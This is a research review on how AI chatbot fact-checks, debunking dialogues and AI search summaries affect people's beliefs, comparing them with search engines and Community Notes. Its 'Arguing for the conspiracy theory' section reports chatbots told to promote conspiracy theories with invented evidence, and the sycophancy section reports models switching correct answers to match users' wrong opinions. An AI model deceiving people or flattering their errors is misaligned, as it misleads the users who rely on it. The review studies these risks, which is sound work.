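The other 34 headlines together took away about one more point, although ChatGPT was right about 21 of them.

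The human checks raised discernment by 18.1 points, 15.6 of which came from greater belief in true headlines. Belief in the false headlines hardly changed, possibly because people already doubted most of them. That would have left more to gain from confirming the true headlines, but ChatGPT confirmed only three.

The 18-point difference comes from comparing human checks that were always clear and right with AI checks that were right about 21 of 40 headlines, so it doesn't measure the advantage of people over AI. DeVerna wrote the human checks for the experiment, opening each with a plain statement of whether the claim was true and adding a comment on how reliable the publisher was. The researchers also added these checks a year after the rest of the experiment, at the request of reviewers, and by then some participants may have known how the stories turned out.

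The true headlines were more recent than the false ones. ChatGPT 3.5 couldn't search the web, and many of its "unsure" answers included a statement that it had no information. DeVerna and colleagues call this the "breaking news problem" and suggest live search as a remedy.

### Verdicts from newer models

Renault and colleagues tested fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity, which can both search online. The checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks did in earlier studies, though the comparison is rough because those studies used different claims and participants.

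A paper by He and colleagues gives more detail on what happens when the AI is wrong. Participants rated how much they trusted eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each one with a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.1 with web search, and then rated it again. The researchers assigned the chatbots in the first study, and participants chose one in the second. These are the average changes in trust.

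| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change, first study | Change, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered people's trust in the headline about as much as a correct one raised it. With false headlines, people followed correct verdicts more than wrong ones, perhaps because they already doubted the headlines.

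If people mostly follow whatever verdict they get, the disappointing result with ChatGPT 3.5 and the good result with Grok and Perplexity can both hold, because the verdicts differed. The first study's figures show roughly how much that matters. Take a chatbot that is right about 85% of headlines and wrong about the rest. It would widen the gap in trust between true and false headlines by:

(0.85 × 0.93 − 0.15 × 0.96) + (0.85 × 0.78 − 0.15 × 0.45) = 0.65 + 0.60 = about 1.2 points

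Now give the same people ChatGPT 3.5's verdicts, with 15% of true headlines called true, 20% called false and 65% left open, and 90% of false headlines called false:

(0.15 × 0.93 − 0.20 × 0.96 − 0.65 × 0.63) + (0.90 × 0.78 + 0.10 × 0.49) = −0.46 + 0.75 = about 0.3 points

The benefit shrinks by three-quarters, even though people in this calculation are as willing to listen to an AI as before. With the second study's figures, it falls less, from about 1.5 points to 0.9, because an "unverifiable" verdict slightly raised trust in true headlines in that study.

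How people respond to a chatbot's doubt therefore matters, and the experiments conflict on this. ChatGPT's "unsure" answers made people more likely to believe false headlines, while the label "unverifiable" made He's participants trust them less. The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT often wrote that the event was possible but that it had no information, which a reader could take as mild support. He's chatbots opened with the bare label "Unverifiable", which sounds more like a warning.

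He and colleagues had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change could come from thinking about a headline a second time. That can't explain why trust in true headlines rose after one verdict and fell after the other. A bigger limitation is that the false headlines all came from fact-checking sites, and the researchers had told the chatbots to cite such sites where possible. The chatbots judged 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the study, the chatbot and whether the headline was true. They would probably do worse with a rumour that fact-checkers hadn't covered.

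### Partisan bots

When participants in Renault's experiment knew which chatbot had written a fact-check, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's.

People showed little sign of rejecting a checker from the other political side in a study by He and colleagues. The researchers built one left-leaning and one right-leaning chatbot, instructing each to reflect that outlook and restricting its news sources. Participants saw examples of the sources beforehand, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC for one chatbot and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, and most recognised which way each chatbot leaned. Both chatbots still moved trust in the correct direction among liberals and conservatives.

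The chatbot's slant made a difference only when a true headline was unwelcome to the reader's side. A correct verdict then raised trust less if the chatbot seemed politically distant than if it seemed moderate. He et al. found no such pattern for false headlines.

People may have been reacting to Grok's famous owner and public reputation. The chatbots in He's study had no name or history, and participants had to talk to them and see their evidence before giving a new rating. This explanation is a guess, since neither team varied both the brand and the slant of the answers.

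In a study by He and colleagues that let people choose between two chatbots, 89% of liberals and three-quarters of moderates picked the left-leaning one, while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The right-leaning chatbot was modestly less accurate on true headlines, correctly confirming 80% to 86% of them, compared with 88% to 91% for the other. People also follow chatbots' wrong verdicts, so if they sort themselves between chatbots that differ more than these two, they will end up with different errors.

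### Arguing with believers

In the DebunkBot experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo over three rounds, while others talked to it about something unrelated. The first group's belief in their theory fell by about 20% on average, so someone who had been 80% sure would typically end up about 64% sure. Their belief in conspiracy theories that hadn't come up in the conversation also fell.

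In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the paper, warned readers about problems with the paper's data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern* explains that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset, and that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, which still showed a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. These replications are a better reason for confidence in the result than the correction, which could only repair the original data.

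The method has also worked on other beliefs, including doubts about vaccines and climate change. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, applied it to one of the oldest kinds of conspiracy theory. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested it before the 2024 US election on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The conversations reduced confidence in those claims more than either an unrelated chat or a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. The second comparison suggests that giving people the evidence against a claim reduces their belief more than only telling them it is false. Tailoring the arguments to people's values as well as to their claims made no difference.

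Hopkins and colleagues also found that the firmest believers changed their minds the most, which is encouraging if it holds up. But people who give extreme answers have more room to move and tend to give somewhat milder answers when asked again.

These were mostly old theories with well-known rebuttals. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) describes newer work in which researchers from Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon showed that chatbots can also counter theories that are still emerging. This weakens the objection that AI debunking only works on settled questions.

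Most replies from a public bot are a single message, so it is useful to know how much the conversation itself adds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which AI tried to change British adults' opinions on political issues. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than reading one message it had written, which made the conversation 41% more persuasive. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. Dividing one figure by the other gives the effect of the message alone:

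2.94 ÷ 0.41 = 7.2 points, and 3.60 ÷ 0.52 = 6.9 points

The conversations moved people by 10 or 11 points, and a single message had about two-thirds of that effect. Opinions on policy aren't the same as beliefs about facts, but the figures suggest that a single message can have much of the persuasive effect of a conversation.

### Arguing for the conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, including Pennycook and Rand, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, with an average belief of about 55 out of 100. The researchers instructed a chatbot to argue either for or against the theory, and in most of the experiments they allowed it to lie. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

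| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, then, the truth had no consistent advantage. One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o argued for this with invented evidence, their confidence rose to 99%. In the first two experiments, people also thought a chatbot arguing for a theory made stronger arguments and gave them more new information than one arguing against it.

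Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its power to mislead by about two-thirds but barely reduced its power to debunk. In about 15% of these conversations it didn't argue for the theory, and often presented the evidence against it. In the rest it could still mislead by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out context, so a fact-checker might find nothing false in the answer.

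GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. A company can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but Claude, Gemini and Grok followed them in 88% to 97% of conversations.

The researchers then told the participants they had misled about the deception and gave them a second conversation that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The participant worried about chemicals from aircraft ended at 10% belief. But the correction came immediately and from the same source as the falsehood, and few people whom a chatbot misleads at home will get one.

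Debunking also produced large changes in belief more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Debunking had much more influence on what people said they would post, too. After a debunking conversation, the proportion who said they would publicly share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. Conversations in which Claude, Gemini or Grok promoted the theory raised that proportion by 4 to 9 points, and these increases could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they share publicly than about what they privately believe.

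Like the DebunkBot results, these show what chatbots can do under instruction, and an ordinary assistant may behave differently.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at a British government institute that tests AI models, compared chatbots with search engines, which people would probably have used instead. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four issues using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

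Researching an issue made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less, and chatbots and search worked about equally well. In the researchers' statistical model, the effect of researching an issue was 0.26, and the extra effect of using a chatbot was 0.02, with a range from −0.09 to 0.13. That range lies within the limits the researchers had set beforehand for a negligible difference, but it still means a chatbot could be about a third less effective than search or 50% more effective. Chatbot users finished in 17.9 minutes, compared with 19.8 for search users.

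Both kinds of research also moved people's own opinions in a progressive direction, by about the same amount. If researchers had surveyed only chatbot users, they could easily have attributed this shift to the chatbot.

In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to support what the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed what people learned, compared with the standard version. In the conspiracy experiments, however, instructions had a large effect. One likely reason for the difference is that people in the British experiment were looking up facts on a broad issue and had several statements to rate. In the conspiracy experiments, the chatbot spent the whole conversation on a single claim that the participant had brought up, and it could invent evidence.

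The UK AI Security Institute, where the team works, summed up the result as chatbots leaving people "better informed, not worse". That is fair for the models and issues tested, but both sides of the comparison have since changed. Most of the models lacked the web search that current assistants have, and the search engines in the experiment represented search without AI, which is now hard to find.

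American results are similar. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports on two nationally representative samples in which people were given ChatGPT, Google or nothing to help with questions about crime rates and vaccine safety. Those given ChatGPT learned more than those given nothing, and about as much as those given Google.

A chatbot that draws on a reliable source can inform people better than the same source on a web page. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot with access to California's official voter guide and compared it with a digital version of the guide during the November 2024 referendums. Voters who used the chatbot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. Less-informed voters also felt that getting information took less effort. These results favour the benefit view, but the voters were asking about ballot measures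 that an official document had already explained.

### Whether an AI label matters

Fact-checks can still work when readers know that AI helped produce them, even though people often say they distrust AI. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, by Chae and Tewksbury, reports three experiments with 3,978 people, some of whom were told that AI had helped produce the fact-checks they read. The checks improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, even among those with no particular liking for AI. In some cases the label made Republicans see less political bias in the check.

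*Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 480 people rated AI fact-checks lower in quality than human ones. Checks that they attributed to people and AI working together got higher ratings.

These findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured opinions of the fact-check, while Chae and Tewksbury measured whether people's beliefs were accurate afterwards. A reader can think poorly of a machine's fact-check and still remember that the claim was false.

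The AI label seems to make people think both that machines are objective and precise and that they lack human judgement. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 291 Americans in which trust depended on which of these ideas people had in mind. They thought about the lack of human judgement more often when the AI was said to have weighed evidence than when it was said to have looked for tell-tale features of fake news, although they found the evidence-based method easier to understand. In the experiment that McVerry describes, a conversational style weakened the feeling that machines lack human judgement.

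AI warning labels may work better than other labels for people with little trust in news organisations. In an earlier experiment cited by He and colleagues, they reduced this group's trust in headlines more than labels from other sources did. The title of a report on an experiment with simulated social media posts, *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement* (2025), suggests a similar effect. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) reports that the conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human, so the perceived source may hardly matter for conspiracy beliefs.

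The label "AI" is less specific than "Grok," however. Chae and Tewksbury's result and the partisan split in Renault's experiment are compatible if people have mild feelings about AI in general and strong ones about particular companies. Outside experiments, users nearly always know which company's assistant they are using.

### Choosing when to ask

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers decided who would get an AI verdict and on which claims. Outside the experiments, people decide this for themselves, and those who seek a verdict may differ from those who don't.

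One of DeVerna's groups could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answer for each headline. On average, they opened it for slightly more than half of the headlines, but about half of the people opened nearly all the answers and the rest opened only a handful. The group was no more likely to check false headlines than true ones. Offering the checks changed discernment by −0.3 points, which is effectively no change.

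People who chose to see ChatGPT's correct verdict that a headline was false were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than people who hadn't looked. This gap could appear even if the correction worked. Suppose half of a group is inclined to believe a false headline and looks it up, and the answer lowers belief in this half from 60% to 55%. If only 25% of the other half believe the headline, those who looked are still 30 points more likely to believe it. DeVerna and colleagues suspect that many people had made up their minds before they clicked and wanted confirmation, or wanted to see whether the AI was wrong.

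Random assignment avoids such misleading comparisons, but the participants include many people who would never have asked a chatbot. The second study by He falls between random assignment and free choice, because people chose their chatbot but had to consult it about all eight headlines to earn their $4. The effects were about as large as when the researchers chose the chatbot.

Doubt probably makes people easier to persuade. Someone who types "is this true?" is often unsure, which makes them more like the undecided people in Costello and Pelrine's experiments than the committed believers in the earlier ones. This doesn't apply to a person on X who tags Grok to embarrass somebody, because that person has no doubt. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI changed their beliefs more, in either direction, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Frequent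 users also tend to trust AI more, so it isn't obvious whether the effects would be larger or smaller among them.

Luettgau and colleagues note that there is very little field data linking chatbot use to what people later believe or do. Researchers could test this better by giving a random half of participants free access to an assistant for several months, letting them ask whatever they liked, and measuring everyone's beliefs about claims circulating at the time. The study would need a very large number of participants, because most would ask about only a few of the claims.

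Some AI verdicts may soon reach people who didn't ask for them. Rand said in The Wall Street Journal's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026) that debunking bots were coming to X and Facebook, where anyone who opens the comments under a post could read the bot's reply. Those readers would be in much the same position as the participants in DeVerna's experiment who saw a verdict under every headline.

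## Whether people question the AI's answer

A wrong verdict does less harm if readers open the sources, compare them and notice a problem. In his objection to Grok, Alex Mahadevan assumes that most people skip these steps. Click records mostly support this assumption, but chatbot users describe themselves as more careful.

### Clicks under an AI summary

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is based on the browsing records of 900 American adults who had installed a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary.

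| What the person did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Whether or not the page had a summary, people usually didn't click on a result. About two-thirds of visits to either kind of page led to another Google search or to a site that wasn't among the links.

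Part of the gap between 8% and 15% may come from differences in the types of search. Someone who types the name of their bank wants to go to the bank's site and will usually click, but Google seldom writes a summary for such a search. When Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 queries, Google gave AI answers to 49% of questions and only 4% of searches for a particular site. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) uses browsing data from the same period and adds statistical controls for the type of query and each user's habits. It makes no claim about cause, because users were not randomly assigned to see summaries.

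*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a randomized field experiment in which summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and raised the number of searches without any click by 33%. Users were no more satisfied with the summaries than without them. Pew's drop in clicks from 15% to 8% is a fall of 47%, not much larger than the 38% in the experiment, so the summaries themselves probably account for most of it.

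These figures cover every kind of search, including simple ones, such as looking up a date, where people had no reason to click once they had the answer. People who doubt a claim may click more often. But anyone who reads only the summary can't tell whether its sources support it, and in the studies of AI Overviews, the sources quite often didn't.

### What chatbot users say they do

The main evidence on chatbots is self-reported. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 4% of respondents in 27 countries said they always or often clicked through to news sources from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media.

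It would be easy to conclude that 96% of chatbot users ignore the sources. However, the 4% is a share of all respondents, and only 9% of them used chatbots for news at all. Among those users, the share is:

4 ÷ 9 = 0.44

Both numbers are rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 53%. A little over four in ten is a fair summary. The share also seems to vary by country. In South Korea, 14% of people use chatbots for news and 8% regularly click through, so more than half of users do. In the UK, the figures are 4% and 1%, or perhaps a quarter of users.

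Chatbot users who click on links are more likely than search or social media users to do so to verify the news or learn about its source. They are less likely to mention wanting more detail (51%, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users). Doubt is therefore a more common reason for clicking among chatbot users. This may be partly because people who follow the news closely use chatbots for it much more than others do.

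Four in ten people say they click "always or often", while only 1% of visits with a Google summary led to a click on it. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because one is a share of people and the other is a share of visits. People may also remember the times they checked better than the times they didn't, and the Google figure includes people who never asked for an AI answer.

### Links taken as proof

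Interviews show how some people decide whether to look beyond a chatbot's answer. For *Where Information Comes From*, by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), researchers in India and the United States interviewed adults who used chatbots at least weekly and kept up with current events. The researchers asked them to share their screens and think aloud as they used a chatbot.

Most interviewees treated the presence of links as proof that an answer was accurate. They opened the list of sources or hovered over it to see which sites it included, but they rarely read the pages, because they assumed the chatbot had reported them correctly. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". An Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library".

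An experiment by Li and Aral suggests that people commonly trust AI answers that have references without checking the links. The researchers showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults information on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. All of it came from Google's AI Overviews, but some participants saw it presented as ordinary search results. People trusted the text less when they thought AI had produced it. Adding references raised their trust in the AI version, and broken or invented links raised it as much as working ones. The effect of references was larger among people with less education.

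Li and Aral also tried colouring the text to show how confident the AI was in each part. This lowered trust whether the confidence shown was high or low. Designers hope such highlighting will tell people which parts to doubt, but here it worked more like a general warning.

CNTI's interviewees did check some answers. They checked when the stakes were high, for example by confirming their legal rights with a government site or a law firm. They also looked into answers that clashed with what they already thought, but mostly didn't check those that felt right. One Indian interviewee checked ChatGPT's answers about gold prices against their own thinking.

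Well over half of the people in CNTI's interviews recalled getting inaccurate information from a chatbot, though few could describe a case. They tended to correct the chatbot and keep using it, and were much less forgiving of news outlets. CNTI warns that interviews like these can't show how common any habit is, so it avoids giving numbers.

### Asking a second chatbot

When the interviewees did check, they seemed most often to compare the answers of two chatbots. Some turned to a search engine, social media or a person they trusted. Others told the chatbot to use only "verified" sources, but they still had to rely on it to report those sources correctly.

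A second chatbot may well repeat the first one's mistake, as happened with the Chinese cargo planes, because it has found the same web pages or been trained on much of the same text.

Agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the same articles can mislead both. Suppose each chatbot gets 85 of 100 yes-or-no claims right. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right about 72 times and both wrong about twice, so when they agree, they will be right 97% of the time. But if 10 of each chatbot's 15 errors come from misleading articles that both find, both will be right about 80 times and both wrong about 10 times. When they agree, they will then be right only 89% of the time, which is little better than the 85% for one chatbot alone.

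People may also push two chatbots towards the same wrong answer by asking both the same slanted question.

### Neutral and leading questions

One person might ask a chatbot, "Does taking acetaminophen in pregnancy cause autism?" Another might write, "I'm sure Tylenol in pregnancy causes autism. What do you think?" Both should get the same answer because the evidence is the same, but a sycophantic model is more likely to agree with the second person. The usual explanation is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and raters may prefer answers that agree with them.

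Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 freely downloadable models on about 42,000 trivia and science questions, each with one correct answer. They asked each question on its own, then with a correct or an incorrect opinion attached. Every model was most accurate with a correct opinion and least accurate with an incorrect one.

The models' accuracy depended heavily on how users worded their questions. The models answered about 57% of the questions correctly when the user gave no opinion. Accuracy fell to 28% when the user wrote "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" and X was wrong, and to about 41% when the user attributed the wrong answer to an expert in the field. Opinions that the user was "not very sure" about had the least influence. Whether users claimed to be experts themselves or put pressure on the model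 made little difference.

The drop to 28% probably overstates the problem, because "What do we think the answer is?" can be read as a request to repeat the group's opinion, in which case "X" is the correct reply. The drop to 41% is harder to dismiss, and it also shows that a model can follow a claim that isn't the user's own. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) attributes the same wrong answer to different sources to test whether models defer to the user or to any claim in the prompt. If they defer to any claim, a person who pastes in a rumour without endorsing it could still bias the answer.

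Seo and colleagues found that larger models adopted wrong opinions less often. The models they tested had to answer from memory, whereas many assistants can search the web.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used questions closer to real checks in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*. They put 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches to DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. They then asked again, adding "I believe the answer is Yes" or "I believe the answer is No". When the stated belief was wrong, accuracy fell in five of the six setups, by up to 5.2 percentage points.

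Many individual answers changed despite that modest fall. Without reasoning, DeepSeek changed 12.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones and another 18.4% to "uncertain". Other answers must have become correct for the total to fall so little, and some answers might have changed if the researchers had simply asked twice. The shift to "uncertain" matters because a user who believes a false claim has little reason to reconsider when told the matter is open.

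Reasoning didn't reliably prevent sycophancy. With reasoning on, the models changed a correct answer to "uncertain" less often, but changed "uncertain" to the user's wrong answer more often. Qwen switched to the user's wrong answer in 56.1% of the cases where it had been uncertain. An instruction to judge independently raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 points but didn't raise DeepSeek's or Doubao's.

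Companies may have trained newer models to resist leading questions that end in "right?". Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on personal choices such as what to name a cat. Newer models were less likely to say yes to "Luna is the better choice, right?" than to "Is Luna the better choice?", while older models tended to be more likely to. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", 105 of the 106 models agreed more often, by 24 points on average. Someone who tested only questions ending in "right?" would therefore wrongly conclude that newer models no longer lean toward the user's view.

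Parikh also found that nearly every model agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?", which seems to contradict Seo's finding that hesitant opinions carry the least weight. The difference may come from the questions. Either name could suit a cat, so a model can truthfully agree that Luna might be better, whereas a trivia question has one answer. Parikh's results show how models respond to wording but not how often they give in on facts.

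Sycophantic chatbots can also make people more confident in their existing views without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth, according to research summarised in *SWAY* (2026). But in the British experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, telling GPT-4o to support the user's beliefs made no difference to what people learned about broad issues.

Sycophancy also makes checking only surprising answers a less effective way to catch errors. Suppose a user's hunches are right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no claims, and a chatbot gets 10 of the claims wrong. If the chatbot's errors are unrelated to the user's hunches, about 7 of the 10 will contradict a correct hunch, and the user will look further. If the chatbot errs because it goes along with the user, all 10 will match a mistaken hunch, and the user won't check any of them.

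Users can reduce this risk by leaving their own opinion out of the question. If they have already stated it, the chatbot's disagreement is better evidence than its agreement.

### Search has faults too

Many people who don't ask a chatbot would use a search engine, which can also mislead them. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with Americans, run before AI summaries existed. Participants and professional fact-checkers rated the same popular news articles, and the researchers encouraged or required some participants to search online first. In every experiment, searching made people more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

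| Experiment | When people judged the articles | Increase in false articles rated true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers compared with others | Within 48 hours of publication | 5.7 points |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | Within 48 hours | 7.1 points |
| 3. Same people before and after searching | Three to six months later | 6.6 points |
| 4. COVID-19 articles, before and after searching | Within 72 hours | 6.7 points |
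| 5. Searchers compared with others, with browser tracking | Within 72 hours | 10.7 points |

In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed theirs to false.

Aslett and colleagues think the cause is a "data void", a topic on which a search engine has little reliable material. Unreliable sites copy one another's stories and use phrases that other sites don't. One false article in the fifth experiment warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" returned at least one unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without that word never did. More generally, 77% of searches that used a false article's headline or web address returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. People with weaker digital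 skills were more likely to paste in the headline.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because the researchers didn't assign people to see good or bad search results. People who saw only highly reliable sites were no more likely to believe false articles than people who hadn't searched, but they may have differed in other ways.

In the first experiment, searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points, compared with 5.7 points for false ones. Truth discernment, the gap between belief in true and false articles, therefore grew by 1.5 points, which is close to nothing. In that experiment, searching made people more likely to believe whatever they had looked up, but no worse at telling true from false.

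Other research has found that searching helps. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching the internet. Aslett's fourth experiment was also about COVID-19 but had the opposite result, so the subject alone can't explain the difference. The YouTube study was much smaller, and its participants didn't find the videos very credible even before searching.

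Pasting a headline into a search engine can bring up pages from the people who wrote the falsehood, much as stating an opinion can tilt a chatbot's answer. An assistant that rewrites the question before searching might drop a loaded phrase like "engineered famine" or keep it. Aslett's experiments predate such assistants, so they can't show which is more common.

### Fewer sources and shallower knowledge

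AI summaries seem to offer at least as good a range of sources as search results do. In Pew's data, 88% of summaries cited at least three sources. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit made up 15% of the links in summaries and 17% of those in ordinary results, while government sites made up 6% and 2%. The difference is in how many of the sources people open.

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), a study abstract carried by Digital Scholarship, reports on seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People developed shallower knowledge from AI answers than from web links, even when the core facts were the same. The researchers' explanation is that people who read a ready-made summary don't have to find the information and put it together themselves.

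Participants in these experiments also wrote advice based on what they had learned. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 other people who didn't know which tool the writers had used rated the AI users' advice as less helpful and less trustworthy. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so people with a real stake in the answer might behave differently. Participants were also learning how to do something, which needs more depth than checking whether a claim is true. This may be why chatbots and search engines did equally well in experiments that tested factual knowledge.

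Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, tracked the eye movements of 96 students while they looked things up. A third of them used only AI, a third only a search engine, and a third both. The AI-only group finished fastest and trusted their answers most, but spent the least time looking at sources and made the fewest attempts to compare them. The students with both tools checked the most, and 25 of the 32 tried to confirm something in another source. They also scored highest on a similar follow-up task.

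The experiment supports the idea that a chatbot works best as an addition to search. However, the researchers had told all the students to verify their answers, and without that instruction students might never use the search engine.

AI doesn't always make learning shallower. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly gave some undergraduates access to AI while they studied a new topic. Those students scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and the gain was still there a week later. They did better partly because they spent less time writing and more time looking for information. Whether people who use AI look for fewer sources may depend on what they do with the time it saves.

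### Checking skill over a month

People who rely on AI to check claims could get worse at checking them themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether captioned news pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

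The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items people discussed with it. But on the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline came from people becoming worse at recognising fakes.

This is weaker evidence of lost skill than it may appear. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so it is unclear whether people would have done worse by the third session without it, perhaps from boredom. A lasting loss of skill should also show up at the start of each session, before people had used the chatbot that day. Accuracy at that point fell by only 6.8 points, and the margin of error runs from a loss of 15.3 to a gain of 1.7. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger decline came at least partly from tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot.

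The study also gave people little reason to question the AI. The researchers tested the chatbot on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. Participants who had first misjudged an item changed their minds in 81% of the conversations, which was sensible because the chatbot was nearly always right. The study can't show whether they would have noticed a mistake.

How the chatbot talked to people may matter. Accuracy on fakes before using the chatbot tended to be higher where it had asked guiding questions and lower where it had given away the answer at the start. But the researchers looked at many such features, so some of these links could be due to chance. People who were already good at spotting fakes may also have led the chatbot to ask more questions.

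A month is a short time for habits to change. *The calculator analogy*, a review of how language models affect learning, notes that the technology is too new for studies of its long-term effects. Rani's study measured accuracy, not habits, and no research seems to have followed the same people to see whether they open fewer sources after a year or two of asking chatbots.

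## What happens to fact-checkers and Community Notes

AI assistants could take over fact-checking that people now do, or they could answer questions that would otherwise go unanswered. Researchers can study this best on X, where both Grok's replies and Community Notes are public.

Wack and Warren looked up the Community Notes on the 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok to check. Contributors had written at least one note on 15.6% of them, but only 968 (3.3%) displayed one. Grok gave 30,390 answers about the same posts, or about thirty for every post with a displayed note.

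Grok was also far quicker. Its median reply came after 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after somebody first asked Grok. Only 55 of the 968 posts already displayed a note when the first question came. Most of the delay comes from waiting for ratings rather than writing the notes. Among posts with notes, the median first note was written about half an hour after the first question to Grok, and 45.5% of first notes were written before that question.

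The number of answers overstates Grok's reach, because few people see each one. A typical reply gets 44 views, so thirty replies get about 1,300. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, posts with a displayed note averaged 4.2 million views. Many of those views came before the note appeared, and a few very widely viewed posts raise the average, but one note probably still reaches far more people than thirty replies. Notes also slow a post's spread. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

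### Why X never displays a note that confirms a post

Contributors who write a note have to classify the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". X displays only the "potentially misleading" notes. Wack and Warren traced this to X's published scoring code. Two rules can give a note the Helpful status it needs for display, and neither applies to "not misleading" notes. The rules that reject notes apply to both kinds.

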